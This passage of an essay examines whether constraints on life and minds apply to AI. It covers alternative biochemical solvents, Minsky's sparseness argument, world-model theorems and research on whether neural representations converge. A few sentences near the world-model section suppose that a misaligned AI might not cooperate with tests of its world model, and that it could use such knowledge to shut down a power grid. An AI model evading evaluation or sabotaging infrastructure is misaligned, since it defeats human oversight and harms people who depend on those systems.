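Water isn't on the list, and the committee found "no compelling reason" to limit life to it. The committee thought many of the usual arguments for water came from familiarity with Earth. For example, people often cite the fact that ice floats and so protects the water beneath it from freezing, but floating ice also reflects sunlight, which cools the planet and makes more ice. This effect has amplified many of Earth's glaciations. The committee had a similar worry about carbon. Chemists know far more about carbon than about silicon partly because organic chemistry began as the study of substances from living things. The National Research Council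 remarks that if life had produced silicon-based molecules, silicon chemistry would now be advanced too.

Several other liquids could dissolve the molecules of some kind of life. The temperatures below come from the National Research Council and apply at the air pressure of Earth's surface. Petkowski and colleagues describe the problems with sugar and with very cold liquids.

| Liquid | Range | In its favour | Main difficulty |
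|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0 to 100°C | Dissolves salts and many organic molecules | Breaks down many useful molecules |
| Ammonia | −78 to −33°C | Dissolves many organic molecules | Membranes like ours generally wouldn't form |
| Formamide | About 0 to 220°C | Dissolves DNA, RNA and proteins | Water destroys it, so it lasts only in dry places |
| Sulfuric acid | 10 to 290°C | Abundant in the clouds of Venus | Turns sugar to carbon in under a minute |
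| Methane | −182 to −161°C | Leaves fragile molecules intact | Dissolves very little |
| Nitrogen | −210 to −196°C | Common on cold worlds | Dissolves very little |

The committee concluded that life is possible in forms different from those on Earth. It thought life less likely in liquid methane or nitrogen, but warned that this was "based on few data". Titan, a moon of Saturn, has lakes of methane and ethane, plenty of carbon compounds and a source of energy. The committee reasoned that if carbon chemistry produces life wherever carbon compounds are stable, there should be life on Titan. If there is none, either life is rare even where conditions allow it, or something about Earth, perhaps its water, is special.

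Later work has made life in liquid nitrogen look less plausible and life in sulfuric acid more plausible. Petkowski and colleagues estimated how much of various silicon compounds would dissolve in liquid nitrogen. The simplest reached only parts per thousand, and molecules as complex as a small amino acid stayed below one part per million. The team considers any biochemistry implausible in such cold liquids, whether it uses carbon or silicon. *The Diversity of Exoplanetary Environments and the Search for Signs of Life* (2025) describes a rich organic chemistry in concentrated sulfuric acid, which could be one of the most common liquids in the galaxy.

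The newest candidates are ionic liquids, which are salts that melt below 100°C. They hardly evaporate, so a droplet could persist where water would boil away. Agrawal, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Warm, Water-Depleted Rocky Exoplanets with Surface Ionic Liquids*, made some from ingredients a planet might supply. They put glycine, an amino acid found in meteorites, on basalt and poured hot sulfuric acid over it. After 24 hours at about 80°C in a near-vacuum, a stable ionic liquid remained. On a second rock without glycine, the acid had evaporated completely.

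In *Ionic Liquid Biospheres*, Seager, Bains and colleagues (2026) then surveyed published tests of 52 proteins in 109 ionic liquids. They found that when the liquid was at most 5% water, 71% of the proteins tested kept their natural shape and 65% of the enzymes still worked, although none had evolved for such conditions. This is surprising, but it is far from showing that life could start or survive there. Industrial chemists did most of the tests, and most industrial ionic liquids contain synthetic ions that are unlikely to form on a planet. The ionic liquids that Agrawal and colleagues made are also acidic, so a protein that survives in a milder liquid might not survive in them.

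Cockell still expects life elsewhere to use carbon and probably water. Smithsonian magazine's *How Fundamental Physics Shapes the Diversity of Life*, a review of his 2018 book, raises methanol as a possible alternative to water and cautions against overconfidence based on one planet with a narrow range of conditions. On present evidence, his case for carbon is good, but his case for water is weaker.

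### From organisms to machines

Computers need energy, but they don't need a liquid or Darwinian evolution. They aren't alive, so they don't refute Cockell, but they can solve hard problems without meeting the committee's requirements for life. Limits on living things therefore don't automatically apply to intelligence.

Many of the constraints on organisms come from what they have to do besides solve problems. An animal has to keep working while it grows, whereas a car doesn't have to run until it is fully assembled. An animal also has to find its own food and repair itself with materials that its body can process. It has to reproduce, so it carries the equipment for making another animal. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) draws the same contrast in physical terms between a living cell, which does the work of constructing itself, and a car, which does not. A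 factory makes the car and can use methods that would destroy the finished car. Chipmakers, for example, start by melting silicon, at a temperature far above the roughly 230°C at which organic molecules generally fall apart.

Organisms also need ancestors that could survive. If a change would help an animal only after ten intermediate steps, and the first few would harm it, natural selection will usually eliminate the animals that take the first step, because future benefits don't affect selection. Engineers, by contrast, can keep a useless prototype for years because they expect a later version to work.

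In 1967, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the biophysicist Harold Morowitz proposed that organisms might live above the scorching surface of Venus by floating on bladders of hydrogen. Nothing in physics forbids this. In 1985, the Soviet Union released two balloons that floated in the clouds of Venus for about two days. But as the National Research Council's committee notes, others have asked how such a bladder could have evolved. An ancestor without one could not have controlled its altitude.

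Radio is a similar case. Some fish signal to each other through water with electric fields, but no known organism communicates by radio. The first mutant with a transmitter would have had no other organism to receive its signals. Engineers could build the transmitter and the receiver together. Organisms also failed to evolve silicon computers and wheeled vehicles in four billion years, yet people have built both, so the absence of something in evolved organisms doesn't show that physics forbids it.

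The astrophysicists Mario Livio and Martin Rees argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, that ours may already be close to the limit, and that "no such limits constrain electronic computers". The claim about brains is plausible, since a human brain uses about a fifth of the resting body's energy and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Computers escape those particular limits, but the same physics still constrains them, though to a different degree. They need power and have to get rid of heat, their signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy.

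Livio and Rees also expect the organic stage of intelligence to be brief wherever it occurs, so they think any aliens we detect will probably be electronic. If they are right, most intelligence would fall outside Cockell's constraints, even if he is correct about every living thing in the universe.

Unlike organisms, an AI system that can't make its own chips or generate its own electricity depends on people who can, and they could withhold both. This dependence makes today's systems less dangerous than they would be if they could maintain themselves, but it results from how industry currently works, not from a law of nature. It would matter less if robots came to run the factories and power stations.

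The constraints most likely to carry over from organisms to machines are those that come from the task. An airliner's wings obey the same lift equation as a bird's because both have to fly in the same air. If all thinking systems face similar demands, as Minsky believed, brains and AI systems might resemble each other for the same reason. But two systems can solve a problem in the same way and still have different performance limits. An airliner carries hundreds of people at about 900 kilometres an hour, which nobody could have predicted from studying birds.

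## Ideas that any capable mind would need

Minsky argued informally that thinking beings everywhere would share certain ideas. Since 2024, researchers have proved theorems that make part of his argument precise and that apply to machines as well as organisms.

### Economics and sparseness

Minsky calls his first principle economics, because a mind's power depends on how well it manages limited resources. He argues that a mind needs the idea of a thing to manage space and whatever fills it, and the idea of a goal to manage time, including the time it spends thinking. It also needs a way to remember procedures that have worked.

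A mind needs the idea of objects because no two situations are exactly alike. A scene with 50 features has 2^50, or about a quadrillion, possible combinations of them. A mind that remembered only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could almost never reuse what it had learned. Dividing scenes into objects lets it recognise a wolf on a new hillside. It can also use the same mental machinery on each part of a scene in turn, so an animal can manage with a smaller brain, which is easier to carry and needs less food.

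In Minsky's account, a cause is a feature that helps predict which actions will bring about a result. When many small influences combine, the number of combinations grows exponentially and prediction becomes infeasible. The mind then has to find parts of the problem where an action's effects stay local. Goals help with this, because a mind can replace a hard problem with easier subgoals and check its progress towards each. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed this method in the late 1950s under the name General Problem Solver. Minsky admits he can't prove that every intelligent alien would use it, but he doesn't know of another idea as powerful.

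His second principle, sparseness, is meant to explain why different minds would find exactly the same ideas. Some ideas are far simpler than anything else that would do the same job, so a search that starts with simple ideas finds them first. His main example is arithmetic. If we do without the number 4, two plus two still has to equal something. If we call it 5, then 5 becomes an even number and every later number has to change too, so we have only renamed the numbers. If we instead decide that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 equals 0, and 4 plus 5 equals 3. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but they don't work for counting twenty sheep.

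Minsky attributes this rigidity to the small number of rules behind arithmetic. A short list of rules can have endless consequences, but there aren't many short lists. We usually can't change one consequence slightly by making a slight change to the rules, so no other simple system is close to arithmetic.

### The counting machines

Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow looked for sparseness in Turing machines. A *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a simple imaginary computer. It moves along a tape of symbols one square at a time, and a table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and what it does next. For every computation a modern computer can perform, there is a Turing machine that can perform it too. Minsky set out to list all of these machines, starting with those that had the smallest tables, and see what each one did.

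The first few thousand machines showed only a handful of behaviours. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky regards this as counting and calls these machines A-machines. Machines that count in a similar but not identical way, which he calls B-machines, would need much larger tables of rules. He concludes that a growing mind would almost certainly find ordinary counting long before any alternative.

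The experiment was small. By the usual count, there are 64 Turing machines with two symbols and one internal state, 20,736 with two states, and almost 17 million with three, so the first few thousand are all tiny.

The result may also depend on the kind of machine. On a tape, lengthening a row of marks is one of the easiest ways to keep running without going in circles. As further support, Minsky cites AM, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that rediscovered many principles of arithmetic. But in 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of AM's success to Lisp, the language Lenat wrote it in. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to a Lisp program often produce a meaningful mathematical idea. A search finds whatever is simple in the language it uses, and a brain's "language" might be quite different from Lisp or a tape machine's instructions.

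Some people also manage without exact counting. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers. In 2008, Michael Frank and colleagues reported that Pirahã speakers could match a row of objects one for one while it was in view, but made errors with larger sets when relying on memory. This suggests that exact counting is an invention that a community may or may not make, rather than something every growing mind comes across. Minsky could reply that he was writing about species that build spaceships, and that nobody has built a spaceship without arithmetic.

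Minsky allows that his arguments are weak and may hold only for early stages of mental evolution. He also concedes that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated ideas have all kinds of variants. He adds that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes complex machinery in the brain. He still hopes that even very advanced aliens would keep accounts of space and time. His other candidates for shared ideas are mostly practical, such as utility, linear approximation and simple program-like procedures, and they don't include kindness.

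### Aliens with a different science

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher came to nearly the opposite conclusion in "Extraterrestrial Science", an essay in the same 1985 book as Minsky's. He granted that everyone investigates the same nature, but denied that this must lead to the same science, because what they find also depends on their senses, needs and interests. He imagined jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea with few solid objects. They might compare quantities without numbers, and their geometry might deal with flexible shapes instead of fixed lengths. We could call their work science because it served the same purposes as ours, such as prediction and control, even if we recognised none of its content.

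The jellyfish are a good counterexample to the claim that every mind needs *our* objects, but they don't refute the economics principle. A jellyfish with a small memory still has to pick out whatever stays the same from one moment to the next, perhaps currents or temperature gradients. The principle still holds in a weaker form, in which every capable mind divides its world into reusable parts, but the parts depend on its environment and goals.

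Rescher's argument applies less to today's language models than to aliens, because those models learn from human text and so inherit the questions humans ask. It would apply more to a system that learned mainly from its own experiments or from measurements that people find hard to interpret.

### Is the weather intelligent?

Storms fail Minsky's test for intelligence, but Stephen Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, is willing to call the weather an alien intelligence. He relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the idea that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other process. If so, the weather's computations are as sophisticated as a human brain's. Wolfram imagines a probe that disturbs the swirling patterns on another planet, detects how they change, and disturbs them again,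 in a kind of conversation. A probe from elsewhere might have a similar exchange with a mobile phone tower on Earth, and he sees no abstract difference between the two exchanges.

The principle is a conjecture, and much of the evidence for it comes from very simple programs. One of them, Rule 110, repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are just 256 rules of this kind, yet Matthew Cook proved, in work published in 2004, that Rule 110 can carry out any computation given the right starting row.

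This challenges the sparseness argument, since Minsky and Bobrow went through thousands of machines and found nothing more interesting than counting. But Rule 110 solves a problem only after someone has encoded it in the starting row and worked out how to read the answer. A storm may perform very complex computations, and it can destroy a city, but it doesn't choose its actions to bring about a result, get better at new problems, or plan around the people trying to protect the city. It therefore has no intelligence in the sense of an ability to solve hard problems. Wolfram grants that there is no obvious way to attribute purposes to the weather.

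The Principle of Computational Equivalence, even if true, is therefore not a counterexample to Minsky's claim. A system can have computational power without any particular ideas, but it may still need some to solve problems. Wolfram also expects some concepts to be robust enough to translate from one mind to another. He suggests that our idea of excitement might carry over to dogs, though probably not to the weather. He also speculates that observers very unlike us would perceive different laws of physics. If he were right, the premise that the same laws bind everyone would need rewording.

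### Good regulators

Minsky's principles are hard to test because he never defines an object or a cause exactly. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked on control theory, had published a theorem on a related idea in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, such as a thermostat. In their set-up, the system's state and the regulator's response together produce an outcome. A good regulator makes that outcome as predictable as possible, that is, it minimises the outcome's entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

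As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem, an optimal regulator that is as simple as possible must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. Each state of the system corresponds to one state of the regulator, though several system states can share the same regulator state. For example, a thermostat's image of a room has only two states: "heater on" for every temperature below the setting and "heater off" for every temperature above it.

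The theorem is much weaker than the claim in the paper's title. Its measure of good regulation is predictability, so a heater that always kept the room at 50°C would count as perfect. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that it covers only good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. The "model" can also contain no information about the system. If the same response works in every state, the simplest regulator always gives that response.

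Virgo and colleagues proved a new version for agents that see only part of their surroundings. Whenever such an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial as well. In some cases they must be, because researchers have built many simple artificial creatures that do their jobs without any apparent internal model, which suggests that keeping something under control doesn't by itself require much knowledge.

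### Knowledge of causes

An agent needs to know more to keep making good decisions after its environment changes. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, so the symptoms no longer indicate what they used to. The doctor can't relearn the job by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To do well on this ward, and on others with different changes, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other.

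Correlations alone aren't enough to tell cause from effect. Records in which infection and fever occur together could look the same whichever one caused the other. The difference shows only when somebody intervenes, for example by giving a drug that lowers the fever without acting directly on the infection.

Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, an agent must have this knowledge. An agent's *regret* is how much worse it does, on average, than the best possible agent. If its regret stays below some small limit after every local change to any part of the environment, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. The model's error shrinks in proportion to the regret and is zero for a perfect agent. In the proof, the agent faces random mixtures of changes, and the exact mixtures at which its best decision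 switches are used to calculate the probabilities that connect causes to effects.

The theorem assumes an agent that copes with every local change to every variable, which no real agent does. An agent that copes with fewer changes probably has a less complete causal model. The theorem also applies only to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, though Richens and Everitt expect that it could extend to others. Still, it gives a far more precise reason than Minsky's for expecting a versatile mind to understand causes, and it holds whether the agent is a doctor or a machine.

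### How an agent's choices reveal a world model

A *world model* is information in an agent that can be used to predict what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of long-term goals must have one, even if its environment never changes.

The environment has a finite number of states. Each time the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state with a fixed probability that depends only on the current state and the action. For example, a robot might press a button beside a sticky door that opens with probability *P* each time and then closes again. An accurate world model would include a good estimate of *P* and of every other such probability.

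A goal is a sequence of subgoals, and its *depth*, *n*, is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include alternatives, such as a maintenance robot either repairing a machine, in many steps, or fetching an engineer. The agent's *failure rate*, *δ*, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. On every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the highest chance any agent could have. If the highest chance is 60% and *δ* is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

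To find out what such a robot knows about the door, we can offer it a choice between two bets:

1. Choose a number of button presses, *N*, and a threshold, *k*.
2. Give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can step left, then press the button *N* times and have the door open *at most* *k* times. Or it can step right, then press the button *N* times and have the door open *more than* *k* times.
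3. See whether it steps left or right.
4. Repeat this for every *k* from 0 to *N*, and note where the robot switches from right to left.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only pick the likelier outcome. As *k* rises, the likelier outcome changes from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*". A perfect agent switches when the two are about equally likely, which happens when *k* is close to *P* × *N*. If *N* is 100 and the robot switches at 30, then *P* is about 0.3. We can work this out from the robot's choices without looking inside it, so those choices must contain information about *P*.

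An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, but not by much. With *δ* = 0.1, it can pick a bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least 0.9 times the other's, which means at least 47.4%. Richens and colleagues show that the error in the estimate of *P* is therefore at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Suppose that the door opens half the time and *N* is 25. Each press adds two subgoals, and the first step adds one more, so the depth is 51. We would expect 12.5 openings, with a standard deviation of √(25 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.5. A standard inequality in statistics guarantees that the robot switches within 2.5/√0.9, or about 2.6, openings of that number. Dividing by 25 gives a maximum error of about 0.105. Here are some other cases:

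| True probability *P* | Failure rate *δ* | Depth *n* | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.0105 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5,001 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.00067 |

Ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times the depth. In the third case, the agent might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but it must still know the probability to within about 0.03. In the last case, the error could be two-thirds of the true value. An agent can therefore be very competent and know little about rare events, including rare disasters.

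Agents that care only about the next step don't need a world model. If one button is more likely than another to open a door, a short-sighted robot only needs to know which one. It would behave the same way whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about the size of any individual probability. This partly supports the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations because the world is its own best model. He could be right about a robot that only reacts to what is in front of it, but the theorem rules out a robot that reliably carries out long plans without the information in a world model.

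The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, never acts at random, and can get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails wherever something irreversible can happen, such as the agent's own destruction. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions to see what happens when real agents don't meet the conditions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered deeper goals. This result is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

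### Chance, hidden states and memory

Two papers from 2026 remove some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, so randomness doesn't let a capable agent avoid learning about its world. The proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For a door that opens half the time and a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.013 at depth 5,001.

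Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds for agents that can't see the whole state. Surprisingly, this includes an agent to which every state looks the same. In the proof, the agent has no time limit, and its best strategy after the first step is to move at random until the right things happen. It needs to know the probabilities only to pick the better bet at the start. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the real states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent that can't tell any states apart can be perfect without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

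*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that don't know which of several environments they are in. It proves that if two environments require different actions in the same place, a nearly optimal agent must tend to arrive there with different memories in each. The paper tests this in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to reach either the upper or lower end, and in half the cases the "up" and "down" controls are swapped without warning.

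Always committing to one branch would succeed half the time. An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because it often dithered at the fork until time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When they first reached the fork, they had no evidence about the controls, and Yamin and colleagues could not tell from the agents' internal states which version the agents were in. After the agents had tried one branch and returned, the team could tell at least 97% of the time. The team also used one agent's memory to predict where a move from the fork would lead. These predictions were wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for guesses that ignored the memory.

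A second theorem in the same paper shows that an agent's memory can contain enough information to reconstruct the local effects of its actions. But the theorem has to assume that the memory can already be used to predict how well the agent would do on a set of one-step test goals, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

### What the theorems leave open

Under the conditions of these theorems, an agent that can achieve many long-term goals must have learned how its actions change the world, and one that copes with many changes to its environment must have learned about causes, whatever its material or design. This requirement also limits capability, because an agent can't be reliable over long plans in a domain whose workings it has had no way to learn. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. But people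 face the same limit, so it gives them no advantage over machines that can learn more or faster.

The theorems do not show that all capable minds must share the same concepts. The theorist chooses what counts as a state and defines the goals in those terms. A robot with goals about doors has to know about doors, and Rescher's jellyfish, with goals about currents, would have to know about currents, but nothing in the mathematics requires the two to describe the sea in the same way. Minsky's claim that every mind would use objects and numbers remains a conjecture.

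The theorems also don't settle how an agent stores what it knows. It might keep a table of probabilities or spread the same information across billions of numbers in a neural network. Someone could even encrypt an agent's memory and have it decrypt each piece as needed. The agent would behave exactly as before, so the button test, which uses only behaviour, would give the same answers. Whether trained networks tend to store information in similar ways is a question for experiments.

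Richens and colleagues' proof also leaves the agent's goals open. The goals come from outside, and the agent has to be good at pursuing whichever one it receives. This makes the button test less reliable on a misaligned system, which might have reasons not to cooperate. If the test does work, people could use the recovered model to check whether an agent's plans are safe. But an accurate world model is useful for almost any objective, so the knowledge an AI system needs to keep a power grid running would also help it shut the grid down.

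## Whether trained AI systems become alike

A neural network encodes each input as a pattern of numbers, called its *representation* of the input. Two networks could give the same answers to questions about wolves and still encode wolves quite differently. Experiments suggest that networks become more alike in some ways as they improve, but researchers disagree about how much and why.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

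Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data and for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on sentences might both learn a similar model of that world.

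Huh and colleagues compared neural networks by looking at which inputs each network represents as similar. They couldn't compare the networks number by number, because one may use 1,000 numbers for each input and another 4,000, and the first number in one has nothing to do with the first number in the other. They first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training data and objective. The models that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied much more.

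They then compared vision models, which received pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which received only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions resembled the vision models' representations of the pictures.

The similarity score counts shared neighbours. For each picture, we find the *k* other pictures that the vision model encodes most similarly. We then find the *k* captions that the language model encodes most similarly to that picture's caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Here is a made-up example with six pictures and *k* = 2:

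| Picture | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | dog, sheep | dog, sheep | 2 |
| Dog | wolf, sheep | wolf, sheep | 2 |
| Sheep | cloud, dog | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Cloud | sheep, aeroplane | aeroplane, car | 1 |
| Aeroplane | cloud, sheep | car, cloud | 1 |
| Car | aeroplane, cloud | aeroplane, cloud | 2 |

The lists share 9 neighbours out of a possible 12, so the score is 0.75. The vision model puts the sheep next to the cloud, perhaps because both are white and fluffy, while the language model puts it with the other animals. Two unrelated networks would still share some neighbours by chance. With *n* pictures, their expected score is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 2/5 = 0.4 here.

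The real test used 1,024 captioned pictures and ten neighbours, so the chance score was about 0.01. Scores between language and vision models reached about 0.16, or 16 times the chance level, but even at that score more than eight of every ten neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong similarity obscured by noise or weak similarity with major differences still to explain.

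Evidence that doesn't depend on this score comes from joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. The hybrid often works once researchers fit a simple conversion between the two. In one case Huh and colleagues describe, a single linear conversion let a language model answer questions about pictures that a separate vision model had encoded.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why trained networks might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so general-purpose networks have fewer possible solutions. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, an idea similar to Minsky's sparseness argument.

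Huh and colleagues also work out an idealised case, in which every event leaves its own distinct trace in every kind of data, and networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Such a network makes the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(*a* and *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))].

Suppose clouds are present 20% of the time and rain 10%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 2% of the time. If they coincide 8% of the time, that is four times as often as chance would produce. This ratio is the same whether a network learns from photographs or from words, so both kinds of network give clouds and rain the same similarity.

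Real data don't meet this condition. A photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption rarely mentions everything in a picture. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, the score rose, as their account predicts. They don't expect narrow systems to converge, because a system that only has to keep a car in its lane may do best with shortcuts that are useless for other tasks.

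### Neighbours, distances and chance

Larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, wider networks use more numbers for each input, and unrelated patterns match by coincidence when there are many more numbers per input than test items. Some networks in the study had eight times as many. Second, deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, any of which could match well by coincidence.

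To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then recomputed the score, including the search for the best layers. They repeated this many times and set the zero point at the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. If the real score is 0.30 and the zero point is 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

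Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. The correlation for shared neighbours, which measure whether two models place the same items close together, stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but found little evidence that they converge on an overall layout. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

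A correlation of 0.45 remains after the correction, and the correction itself may have caused some of the drop. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that CKA's chance level is higher for some layers than for others, so a correction based on the best of all layers can subtract more from larger models. In one family of language models, this correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose a middle or final layer in advance and prepared the data as in the original study, the corrected trend kept its direction. Whether networks converge on an overall layout is still an open question.

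In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected to comparing local scores with global ones. Local neighbour scores depend only on which items are related, while CKA, a global score, also depends on how far apart the items are, so the two differ in more than scale. To separate these differences, they used a global score that ignored distance. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more.

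You and colleagues then made both scores sensitive to distance. If a shared link has length *d*₁ in one network and *d*₂ in the other, after adjusting for overall scale, it counts as

exp(−|ln(*d*₁/*d*₂)| / *τ*),

where a smaller *τ* makes the test stricter. The last two columns give the average share of the original score that remained.

| *τ* | Weight of a link 10% longer in one network | Neighbour score left | Tree score left |
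|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

As the test became stricter, the advantage of larger models faded for both neighbours and trees. This is more informative than the fall in scores, which a stricter test was bound to cause. As networks improve, they group items in increasingly similar ways, but the distances they place between items are much less similar.

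The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it first looks, because the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score with *k* = 1. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared. The trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but there was no established trend in their number with model size.

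Different distances also don't necessarily mean different knowledge. In a simple mathematical model, Shi and colleagues proved that two networks with different training objectives can learn the same relations and have the same ordering of distances from shortest to longest, yet differ in the lengths, as if one of two maps had compressed its longer distances. Some of their models' predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet the assumptions, so this explains how such a mismatch can arise, but not how often it does.

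The size of the test matters more than any of these corrections. If a collection contains only two cars, almost any pair of networks will make them neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision model with a language model on larger collections. With ten neighbours per item, their similarity score fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pictures to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, stayed about as similar as before. In a collection with many cars, a vision model may place a car closest to others in the same pose, while a language model may place its caption closest to captions about the same model of car.

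The score held steady only when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, or 10,000 in a collection of a million. Shi and colleagues attribute the score's collapse at least partly to this change of scale, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller region when the collection is dense. Their explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that the rise in similarity with language ability levels off among recent models.

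Nearly all this work uses text, still images or video. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly begun to test the hypothesis on networks that predict the effects of actions. The world-model theorems are about that kind of prediction, so we can't yet use the neighbour scores to judge whether capable agents store their world models in similar ways.

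### What makes networks similar

Even partial similarity between networks would be evidence of a general constraint on minds if the world caused that similarity. But networks may also be similar because they learn from the same data, share an architecture or imitate people.

Some of the best evidence that models become alike because they learn about the same world comes from chemistry and biology. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins that take different kinds of input. The better models had more similar representations. Molecules behave the same way whatever people write about them, so imitation of human writing is an unlikely explanation. Shared training data is harder to rule out, since scientific models often learn from overlapping databases.

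Colour is a less clear case. Language models that learn which words occur together arrange colours much as people perceive them. Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the same arrangement from the colours that occur near each other in photographs. But people wrote the text and took the photographs, with cameras designed for human eyes. A bee, which sees ultraviolet light, might arrange the colours of the same flowers differently.

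Architecture can produce similarity before a network has learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity score of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. In this comparison, training made the models less alike. Network size can inflate CKA, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

But if networks that have learned nothing about the world are already alike, the world can't fully explain the similarity. The same paper found that trained models with similar representations could still reason differently. It compares them to mammals, whose early visual areas are very similar across species, although their systems for planning and movement differ.

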